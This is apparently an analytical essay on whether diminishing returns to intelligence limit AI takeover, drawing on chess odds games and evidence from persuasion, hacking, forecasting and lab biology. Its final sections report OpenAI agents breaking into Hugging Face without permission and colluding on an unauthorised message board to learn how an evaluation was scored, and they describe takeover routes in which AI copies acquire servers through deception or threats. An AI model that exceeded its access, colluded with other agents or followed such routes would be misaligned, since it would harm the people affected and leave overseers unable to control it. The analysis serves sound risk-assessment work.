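Diminishing returns also did not prevent dominance in evolution. In Gwern's example, a cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse. A person has about 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, but people still drove many other species to extinction. However, people can use AI to defend themselves, whereas those species could not use human inventions.

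### Power that depends on other people

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor make the most developed case that capability need not bring power. They expect AI to have effects as profound as those of electricity, but they reject the picture of AI as a separate species that might take over. They call "intelligence" and "superintelligence" slippery concepts and use "capability" and "power" instead (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They think that institutions, incentives and regulation determine whether capability brings power, whereas people who fear superintelligence tend to assume that it does (dkalish, *Existential and/or Normal Technology*).

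Their companion guide describes many steps between a more capable model and its effects on society. Developers have to turn the model into a product, users have to learn how to use it, and organisations have to change their rules and structures. People can intervene at each step. Some institutions hardly change. For example, air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it have become obvious.

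Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI itself, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. In their view, even recursive self-improvement would not produce superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to come slowly even if its capabilities advance rapidly, so they say that anyone who adopted their position because GPT-5 was disappointing had misunderstood it.

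They also make two testable predictions. They expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think good forecasters are already close to the irreducible error, meaning the error that better polls would lower but better reasoning would not.

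*AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, disputes the inference that AI is safe because its effects will be slow. It objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too easily from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI resembles past technologies. Electricity took decades to transform factories, but it could not make plans, as an AI might.

External limits on AI also last only as long as people maintain them. dkalish expects the profit motive and competition between the United States and China to overcome many obstacles to AI adoption. According to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan himself has described a fairly near future in which chief executives could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. An executive who always took the AI's advice would keep the title and legal authority but lose much of the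 actual control.

Slow institutions are a weaker defence against an AI that breaks the rules. Changing how a hospital works requires agreement from its staff, insurers and regulators, but stealing its money does not. Gaining soldiers' loyalty or physical control of weapons is harder than stealing money.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept that people must maintain these limits. They write that many limits on AI's power are, "and should be", external to it, and they describe their view as a prescription as well as a prediction. Their argument shows that capability alone is not enough for takeover, but it offers little reassurance if people have given capable systems money, network access and authority.

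### Problems that grow too fast for any computer

A more mathematical argument comes from computational complexity, the study of how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. For some problems, every known exact method soon becomes impractically slow as the problem grows. Suppose each additional item doubles the time needed. A computer 1,000 times faster can then handle only about 10 more items in the same time, and one a million times faster only about 20 more. If most important problems were like this, an AI with a million times more computing power would achieve little more than a person with a laptop.

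Gwern attributes a version of this argument to Naam, who used it against the idea of a sudden intelligence explosion. Naam supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. He calculated that, under that assumption, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern points out that the AI could do better by copying itself.

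The 70% figure also doesn't account for what the team had already achieved. If a team with an intelligence of 1 can build a mind with an intelligence of 2, that mind can do twice as much work as the team and build one of about 2.8. That one could build a mind of about 3.4. Returns diminish, as Naam says, but the series would level off at 4, well above where it began.

Gwern's main reply is that the theory usually concerns exact answers to the hardest cases, and few people need those. The travelling salesman problem is a standard example of a hard problem, but researchers have solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly, and their route through the 1.9 million places mentioned earlier is almost perfect. Some supposed limits also rest on unproved conjectures, which sometimes turn out to be false.

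Hard problems can often be avoided. If a warehouse robot is bad at recognising its surroundings, its owner can put barcodes on the floor to guide it. An AI can also use more computers, and two programs that face the same mathematical limit can differ greatly in speed. Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, remarks that to defeat humanity, robots would only need better rules of thumb than people have, not solutions to every hard problem.

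Gwern also argues that a small advantage can have large effects in a competition. The winner of a race may finish only a fraction of a second ahead but takes the whole prize. Advantages also accumulate. A player with a 55% chance of winning each game has a 59% chance of winning a best-of-five match, 84% for a best-of-101 match and above 99.9% for a best-of-1,001 match. An investor who earns 6% a year instead of 5% has about 60% more money after 50 years.

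The compounding argument answers the claim that slightly better solutions bring only slightly more power, but it assumes that the stronger side can recover from losses along the way. An investor can recover from a bad year, but an AI caught attempting a takeover may not get another chance. If a plan has ten steps that must all succeed, and each has a 90% chance, the whole plan has only a 35% chance. Small improvements in reliability matter a great deal here, as they do in long tasks, but an AI with only a modest advantage would probably fail. Compounding therefore helps an AI that lawfully gathers money or influence over many years more than one that attempts a sudden coup.

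### Chess with missing pieces

Chess provides a rare measurement of how far skill can make up for a lack of resources. In a game at odds, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. Versions of the open-source chess program Leela Chess Zero designed for such games have played on the website Lichess since 2023. By December 2025 they had played over a million games, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025).

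The value of an extra piece in Elo rating points depends on the players' strength, because stronger players make better use of it. A grandmaster quoted in *Chess*, a Straight Dope forum discussion, thought a knight was worth about 1,000 points when the weaker player was near master level, but about 600 when that player was rated around 1800. In the Chess.com thread *piece value*, HGMuller estimated that a pawn is worth about 125 points, because the side with an extra pawn scores about 68% in games between equal computer players.

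Leela's results allow another rough estimate. The highest rating any person has reached is 2882, by Magnus Carlsen, and the best programs are above 3600, according to Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*. The difference between 3600 and the rating a person needs to break even shows roughly what the missing piece costs the program. In the table, classical games give each player 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, and blitz games about three minutes plus a second or two a move:

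| What Leela gives up | Type of game | Rating a person needs to break even | Difference from 3600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Classical | About 2600 | 1,000 |
| Rook | Classical | About 2400 | 1,200 |
| Rook | Blitz | About 2900 | 700 |
| Queen, while the person gives up a knight | Blitz | About 2600 | 1,000 |
| Queen | Blitz | About 2400 | 1,200 |

These figures could be off by a few hundred points, because programs' ratings come mostly from games against other programs. Moving first also matters. Kaufman's *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* reports a survey of queen-odds blitz games from spring 2025, in which a person needed an online rating of 2767 to break even when Leela moved first and 2607 when Leela moved second. Online ratings for strong players are roughly 300 points higher than official ones.

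In early 2026, Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs versions of the chess program Leela on his home computers, offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat it over 30 blitz games. Leela played without its queen, and its opponent played without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the speeds Kaufman allowed. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, came out ahead, by 20 to 14. Leela often blocked the position so that its opponent had to give back material to make progress, and beating it took more than 70 moves on average.

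Hikaru Nakamura, another of the world's best fast-chess players, drew a match at queen odds played at a faster time control than blitz. He then lost 14–2 in blitz at knight odds and 9.5–4.5 at rook odds, according to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

People did better against the chess engine Leela when they had more time to think. In Jerusalem in November 2025, strong players had classical time controls against Leela, which started without a rook and moved at blitz speed. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2166, for a performance rating of about 2321. That was nearly 600 points below the 2909 it had achieved in blitz, with the same handicap, against some of the world's top 50 players. If this carries over to other conflicts, an AI would have its greatest advantage in a crisis that forces people to decide within minutes.

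The Jerusalem games also show how a player with a large advantage can lose it. Everyone who beat Leela played with at least 97% accuracy, as judged afterwards by another program, and some people lost with scores above 90%. Leela kept the position complicated until its opponent made one serious error. After that, the opponent's smaller errors were usually enough for Leela to win.

Leela's success at odds came quickly. Chess programs were already far stronger than any person in 2020, when Komodo lost 5–1 to the grandmaster David Smerdon at knight odds. Leela lost a blitz match to another grandmaster, David Navara, at the same odds in March 2024, but beat Awonder Liang that December with six wins, seven draws and one loss. Its developers had trained it for games with missing pieces. M Ansari, a participant in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, says that Leela looks for the trickiest move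 rather than the strongest, which works well against people but probably less well against other programs.

How much chess programs can still improve depends on the opponent. The best programs may have almost nothing left to gain against perfect play, but they were still gaining against people who make mistakes long after they had surpassed the world champion. Something similar could be true in politics or war, where every human opponent makes mistakes.

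But the world differs from chess in ways that matter for takeover. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos calls games "a very, very unusual thing" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2021). In chess, both players can see every piece, and a program can practise under exactly the rules it will face. Hidden information alone does not protect people, since computers have also mastered poker. Unknown rules are a greater obstacle, because an AI cannot practise for a war in which it does not know what weapons exist or who will join.

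Some of the differences between chess and the real world favour the AI. An AI in the world might acquire more resources, copy itself and persuade people on the other side to defect, none of which is possible in chess. It could then use a small early gain to achieve the next one.

Other differences favour people. A chess player cannot unplug the opponent, call in allies or refuse to play. Some handicaps are too large for any skill to overcome; a player with only a king, for example, cannot win. Kaufman's prize also excluded anyone suspected of using a chess program. Without that rule, even a casual player with an extra queen would have beaten Leela almost every time by copying the moves of another strong program.

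## What AI has gained in persuasion, hacking, forecasting and science

Takeover scenarios usually involve an AI that persuades people, hacks computers, predicts its opponents' actions or makes scientific discoveries that people cannot match. Researchers have now measured AI in each of these fields, so the dispute about intelligence and power no longer depends only on analogies with chess programs and chief executives. Better models have kept scoring higher on most of the tests, and have sometimes beaten the best people. Their effect outside the tests has been smaller because of shortages of other things, such as audience attention and skilled laboratory workers.

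### Persuasion

The first large experiments on AI persuasion found steeply diminishing returns. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested political messages written by 24 language models on about 26,000 Americans. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Their advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, which the best models already did almost perfectly.

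Skill can make more difference in conversations. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), by many of the same researchers, found that models shifted people's opinions by about 1.6 percentage points more for each tenfold increase in training compute. Training a model specifically to persuade, or giving it better instructions, helped more than making it larger.

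By 2026, AI had overtaken the most skilled people the researchers could recruit. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, received pay for their research and could win £1,000. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics:

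| Persuader | Average change in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI's lead over the debaters came from speed. A debater's typical reply had 54 words and took 95 seconds, while the AI's had 294 words and took less than a second. When held to human speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted its effect, more so than the number of accurate claims.

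This kind of advantage is limited by how much people will read. At full speed the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, against 12 when slowed down, and the difference added about 4 points to its persuasive effect. If tripling the number of claims again added another 4 points, the AI would need to make about 110 claims to gain them. Its side of the conversation would grow from about 1,900 words to 5,700, which would take an average reader about 24 minutes. Few people would read that much from a stranger about a policy they had not asked about.

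Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The fourth experiment comes closest to testing this. Each participant received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person, compared with 6.6 pence for trained canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. However, donating part of a £1 bonus to charity is very different from handing over a password or betraying an employer.

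Most of the effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

The researchers in these experiments paid people to have the persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, paid 3,160 people to use a chatbot but let them choose what to talk about. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot began to argue covertly against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It did so only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Eight weeks of this moved support for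 a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. Another group had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved support by 21 points.

On a finer scale that combined three questions, the covert campaign had a small but detectable effect, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's. Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject. But even among people who received the message because of the experiment, the estimated effect was about a fifth of the open conversation's. The chatbot's passing mentions were weak arguments, with a median of 54 words compared with 212 in the open chat. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many conversations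 in which it tried to persuade them as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

Users rated the chatbot as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it, even though its instruction was deliberately mild. Velez and colleagues add that a company could do more by training a model to persuade.

Some evidence suggests that stronger models still persuade better once a conversation starts. In a separate test of open persuasion, Claude Sonnet 5 moved opinion by 0.82 standard deviations and DeepSeek V3.2, an older and cheaper model, by 0.56, though a difference of that size could be chance. Greater skill helps much less with getting the conversation started. Neither experiment covers an AI adviser that an official consults every day, which would have many opportunities to persuade.

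### Hacking

Much hacking begins with a vulnerability, a software flaw that lets an attacker do something the software's makers did not intend. Researchers report the flaws they find to a public catalogue, and AI has made finding them much easier. CyberScoop's "Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized" reported that more than 40,000 were published in 2025. By mid-November 2026, the year's count had passed 100,000, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's "Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025". The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

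Attacks have not increased nearly as fast. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) identified 495 flaws with first evidence of an attack in the first half of the year. That is 1.4% of the number published, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Because the number of published flaws grew so quickly, this share could have fallen even if attacks had increased. But the number of flaws that attackers used within a month of publication hardly changed, with 196 in 2024, 194 in 2025 and roughly 200 in 2026. Of 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI, attackers had used only 14.

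The most likely explanation is that attackers already knew of more flaws than they could use. A criminal also has to find victims who run the faulty program, get past their other defences, turn the access into money and avoid arrest. Finding flaws faster helps little if the other steps still take as long.

These figures are less reassuring about an AI that seeks control. The catalogue mostly lists flaws that people chose to report, so it leaves out any that an attacker has found and kept secret. And while criminals want many victims, an AI trying to copy itself or seize a particular system might need only one flaw in the right place. The share of all flaws that attackers use is therefore almost no help in estimating how hard that would be.

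Defenders have a bottleneck too, because fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. Maintainers have to confirm that each flaw is real, write a repair and check that it breaks nothing else. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses its models to look for flaws in important software so that the owners can repair them. It reported more than 23,000 findings, but only 126 had led to published entries in the catalogue when VulnCheck checked. According to Infosecurity Magazine's "Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes", a critical VulnCheck review of Anthropic's public ledger had by November counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% of these flaws had therefore been marked as fixed.

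Even when a repair exists, people have to install it. Verizon's annual study of data breaches found that the median time to install a repair had risen from 32 days to 43, according to the security company Tenable (2026). Large companies can sometimes keep up. Krebs on Security's "Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws" reports that Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year. A volunteer who maintains a free program in the evenings cannot fix flaws at that rate, even though companies' products may depend on the program.

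Direct tests show that hacking ability is still rising as models improve. Blockport's *Claude Mythos Completes Simulated Attack, Solves 73% of CTFs* describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which takes a human professional about 20 hours. But the simulation had no security team trying to stop the attack.

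Two results in cryptography show how much the returns to intelligence depend on the target. HAWK was a scheme for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. Its designers had entered it in a US government competition for schemes that could withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack. According to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, the attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, and the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

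Cryptographers measure a key's strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving the strength from 128 bits to 64 therefore cuts the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, a factor of about 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers could have compensated with larger keys, but that would have made it less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction. They withdrew it the next day, PostQuantum.com reported in September.

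The attack combined known tools with a symmetry in the scheme that nobody had exploited, and it required no fundamentally new mathematics. Like Log4Shell, the flaw in the previous section that sat in public code for years, the attack suggests that people miss valuable discoveries because too few experts look closely enough. The damage was limited. Anthropic's published program recovers keys only for a smaller version of HAWK, in about three hours and 42 minutes on a large server, according to The Hacker News (2026), and nobody had yet used HAWK to protect real systems.

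The same model also attacked AES, the most widely used cipher for keeping data secret, for about $100,000, similar to the cost of the work that ruined HAWK. It made an existing attack 200 to 800 times faster, a gain of only about eight to ten bits. That attack works only on a weakened version of AES with seven rounds of scrambling, while the version in use has ten. The full cipher, which cryptographers had studied for more than two decades, remains as safe as before.

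In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke without permission into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR described the break-in in its August report "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...".

### Forecasting

Better AI can improve weather forecasts, but only up to a limit that no AI can pass. The simple rule in the previous section, that errors double every two days, implies no such limit, because each halving of the starting error extends the forecast by two days. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that real weather could have one. Errors begin in small, fast-changing features such as gusts and clouds, then spread to larger and slower ones.

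Suppose that errors take five days to spread from medium-sized weather systems to systems twice as large, and that each earlier step, between systems half the size, takes 37% less time than the next. Working backwards, the steps last 5, 3.1, 2 and 1.25 days, and so on. Even an endless series of such steps adds up to only 13.5 days. Finer measurements add steps at the start, but these are too short to extend the forecast much.

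Forecasters were still some way from this limit when AI arrived. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that useful forecasts of daily weather reached about ten days ahead, and that a tenfold reduction in the starting error would extend this by up to five days. Before AI, the range of good forecasts had grown by about one day per decade, according to Peter Bauer and colleagues in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (2015).

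A Google DeepMind model published in August 2026 improved hurricane forecasts by about a day in one step. Its three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, according to AFP's "AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots" (November 2026). The US National Hurricane Center ranks it among its best tools. Michael Lowry's "The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition" (September 2026) compares the model with the centre's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted the paths of storms better, by as much as 30% at five days, but only matched the official forecasts on storm strength. The 30% figure could change a good deal, because part of one season contains few storms.

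The limit itself may be further away than meteorologists thought. In 2025, Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim searched for the starting conditions that would give GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind model, the best forecasts. With those conditions, its forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days. They used the later weather to find the conditions, so their method can't be used to forecast. Such models may also make the atmosphere look too predictable. In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig found that an AI weather model did not reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors, which creates Lorenz's limit.

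No equations let anyone calculate a similar limit for political events, so researchers can only compare AI with the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with ForecastBench, a test in which AI and human forecasters give probabilities for events that have not happened yet. Each forecast's score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

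In October 2025 the institute reported an average score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and 0.101 for the best AI model, GPT-4.5. A well-calibrated forecaster who was always about 91% sure of the answer would score 0.081, and one who was always about 89% sure would score 0.101. The best AI models had been improving by about 0.016 a year. If they kept improving at that rate, they would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028.

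This comparison predates the strongest models of 2026, so it does not show whether AI has since caught up. Catching up would not settle the dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor, who think that good human forecasters are already close to the irreducible error. If they are right, AI scores should level off near 0.08. If AI instead reached 0.06 or 0.05 on the same kinds of question, that would show that even the best human forecasters had been making avoidable errors.

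If a plan depended on how one government would respond to a crisis, moving from 89% to 91% confidence would make little difference. A better forecast also gives no control over the event. DeepMind's model cannot change a hurricane's path, and the residents in that path still have to decide to leave.

### Laboratory science

Mathematical proofs show what AI can do in science when a computer can check the answer. Laboratory work also requires equipment, materials and manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of how much AI helps with this work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that represent the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from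 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

AI made no significant difference to how many people finished the core tasks. Both groups did far worse than anyone had expected:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

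The trial had only nine successes in all, so if AI had doubled the odds of success, the researchers would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. Some results suggested that AI helped. In the AI group, 69% kept cells alive and growing, compared with 55% of the others, and the group got further at 21 of 22 intermediate stages. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6.

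Some people took the result as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain only by practice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits that view because videos show how to hold the instruments. But *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience is a weak protection, because the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic skills. The trial gives this argument some support, since more than half of the novices without AI taught themselves to grow cells, a skill that was supposed to require a teacher.

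The models' mistakes provide another explanation. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the participants' conversations and notebooks for a task that involved joining pieces of DNA. They found that only 29 people in the AI group had a plan that could have worked. The original analysis had counted 56 as choosing the right materials, but many of them had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate for the practical part may have been as high as 41% instead of 21%, and the work by hand may have been less of an obstacle than it first appeared.

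A computer can solve the problem of choosing the pieces, but models from 2025 often gave the wrong answer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. A new trial could therefore show a larger effect even if the participants were no more skilled with their hands.

METR, one of whose researchers helped lead the trial, adds that such experiments measure both a model's ability and the participants' skill in using it. For example, 40% of the AI group never showed the model a photograph of their work. People have since had another year of practice with AI. AI already helps a lot on tasks that need only a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

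Tests suggest that newer models still struggle to plan a whole experiment. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) found that the best models handle many separate steps of copying and inserting DNA but do not reliably combine them into a working plan. The faulty plans look complete and well reasoned, so noticing the error takes experience that a novice lacks.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan on paper how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either the company's Beam model or the Chinese model Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gave material help, but the trial was very small and had one extreme result, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

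AI also has difficulty deciding what to do next in a research project. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave models the records of real laboratory projects up to a decision point and asked for the next step. The best two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory actually decided. The models interpreted past results well, and they often showed that they had the necessary knowledge when given a one-sentence hint. The scores may be low partly because some reasonable choices differed from the laboratory's. *LabBench* has only 20 tasks and comes from a company that works on such systems.

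Choosing experiments well matters because thinking often takes up only a small part of a laboratory project's time. Cells need time to grow, and deliveries and measurements take days. If these delays make up 70% of a project, an AI that did all the thinking instantly would finish only about 1.4 times as fast. An AI that chose experiments well enough to need only half as many could finish about twice as fast, even if it thought no faster than a person.

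## What diminishing returns would change about each route to takeover

How much further AI has to improve before it could take over depends on how the takeover would happen. A single system could improve itself so quickly that nobody could oppose it. Many systems of roughly human ability could act together and win because of their numbers. Or people could hand over control a little at a time, because AI does the work better or more cheaply. Diminishing returns are a serious obstacle to the single system and a smaller one to many systems acting together, but they do little to prevent a gradual handover.

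### One system that pulls ahead of everyone else

In this route, which Nick Bostrom described at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an intelligence explosion gives one AI system a decisive strategic advantage. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a Cold Takes blog post by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, summarises the abilities Bostrom had in mind. The system could hack into software across the world, manipulate people, make a fortune and design cheap weapons that overpower armies. It would also plan well enough to avoid any takeover attempt that people could detect and stop.

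*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI has no ceiling at the human level and that human-level systems would probably lead to superintelligence quickly. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best-known defenders of this view, co-wrote it. The paper points out that computers often spend little time at the human level once they reach it. Go programs, for example, took about a year to progress from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

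Other fields have moved more slowly. The chess program Belle reached master strength in 1983, but no program beat the world champion in a match until Deep Blue did in 1997.

The single-system route requires strong returns to both AI research and intelligence. If AI research did not speed itself up, the leading system would improve gradually, and competitors with similar systems would see it happening. If research did speed itself up but intelligence brought little power, even a highly intelligent system would have to wait for factories, experiments and other people's consent. Someone who gave each condition an even chance and thought them independent would put the chance of both holding at 25%. That estimate doesn't account for whether a system would try to take control or whether its rivals would be far enough behind.

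### Many copies of a human-level system

Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat humanity without being more intelligent than people. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so the chips that trained a human-level system could then run a huge number of copies. His example assumes 10^30 operations for training and 10^14 operations a second to run one copy. The computation used for training would therefore be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. Equivalently, the developer could run several hundred million copies for a year, more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves.

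Today's training runs are much smaller. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. By Karnofsky's method, that much compute would be enough to run only about 32,000 copies for a year. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, it would take almost six years to get from 10^26 to 10^30.

A large company has more chips than a single training run uses, so it makes sense to count copies from the whole stock:

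number of copies = total operations per second ÷ operations per second for one copy

Suppose a model uses 10^12 weights for each token. It needs about two operations per weight, or 2 × 10^12 operations per token. At ten tokens a second, one copy needs 2 × 10^13 operations a second. A million chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second provide 10^21 in total, enough to run 50 million copies.

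The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Copies |
|---|---|
| None | 50 million |
| The chips achieve 40% of their rated speed | 20 million |
| Each copy produces 100 tokens a second | 5 million |
| The model uses 55 billion weights per token, as Amazon's Ergo does | About 900 million |

The calculation also leaves out the extra computation that long documents require, and it assumes that the company serves no customers with these chips.

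Fifty million copies might do less work than 50 million people. Ord guessed that a model uses about a million tokens per attempt at a software task that takes a person an hour and a half. At ten tokens a second, each attempt would take almost 28 hours. Even if every attempt succeeded, 50 million copies running day and night would do as much of this work as about 8 million people on eight-hour days, which is still far more programmers than any company employs.

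Diminishing returns to intelligence would not rule out this route, because it relies on having many copies of an AI. The cost of a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of five to ten each year, so the same chips could run more copies each year even if the best models stopped improving. But adding copies also has diminishing returns, since copies doing research in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and copies trying to persuade people compete for the attention of the same audience.

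The copies would also have disadvantages that a human population of that size does not. They would share the same weaknesses because they have the same weights. If a model misjudges which experiments matter, having a million copies vote would not correct the error. The copies would also have no bodies, so they would need robots or human helpers for physical work. They would run on chips in a limited number of buildings, where people could cut the power.

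Karnofsky expects the copies to deal with this by acquiring an "AI headquarters", property where they can run without being shut down. They might use payment, deception or threats to get people to rent servers for them, or secretly use a company's own servers while appearing to do useful work on them. From there they could earn money, buy more computers and build weapons, until attacking the headquarters would bring unacceptable losses. Each step has some precedent in human crime or rebellion, but Karnofsky calls the account speculative. The copies would also have to complete most of the steps before anyone responded effectively.

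Some danger would remain even if AI were kept scarce. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes a world where companies run few human-level systems but ordinary computers are plentiful as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." In such a world, a single escaped copy could rent servers, earn money and make more copies.

Finally, the copies would need a common goal and a way to coordinate. AI agents coordinated without permission in 2026. In its August report on the break-in at Hugging Face, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, add that agents debated, put pressure on one another and chose leaders. But the agents seem mainly to have wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation,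 which is a much easier goal to share than a plan lasting years.

A plan also becomes harder to keep secret as more copies know about it. If each of 50 million copies had an independent one-in-a-million chance of revealing the plan, an average of 50 would reveal it. However, copies of the same model tend to behave alike, so their decisions would not be independent. Nearly all might keep the secret, or a developer who persuaded one to confess might be able to persuade the rest.

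### People who hand over control step by step

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a route to takeover that involves no attack. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over this work, companies and states have less reason to look after people, and people lose the power to strike or refuse orders. Changes in one part of society can then speed up changes in another, for example when companies that employ few people use their wealth to influence laws.

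For this to happen, AI has to be good and cheap enough to replace people in most jobs, but it does not have to be superintelligent. If the price of an AI ability falls fivefold a year, a system that costs 25 times as much as a worker will cost the same as the worker after two years, even if the most capable systems do not improve. A plateau might even make adoption easier, because companies could redesign their work around a technology that no longer changed every few months.

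Poor reliability might slow the handover at first but later contribute to it, if companies reorganize human work to make AI more reliable. Skorburg (2026) argues in *Will AI Harm Us?* that AI agents are much less reliable than they are capable, and that this currently protects people from a sudden takeover. Skorburg compares them with Waymo's driverless taxis, which first operated in suburban Phoenix, where the roads were new and the weather was sunny. Good results there let Waymo collect more data and expand. By June 2026 its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Skorburg expects companies to make other AI reliable in a similar way, by rebuilding human work around it, and worries more about this than about AI rebelling.

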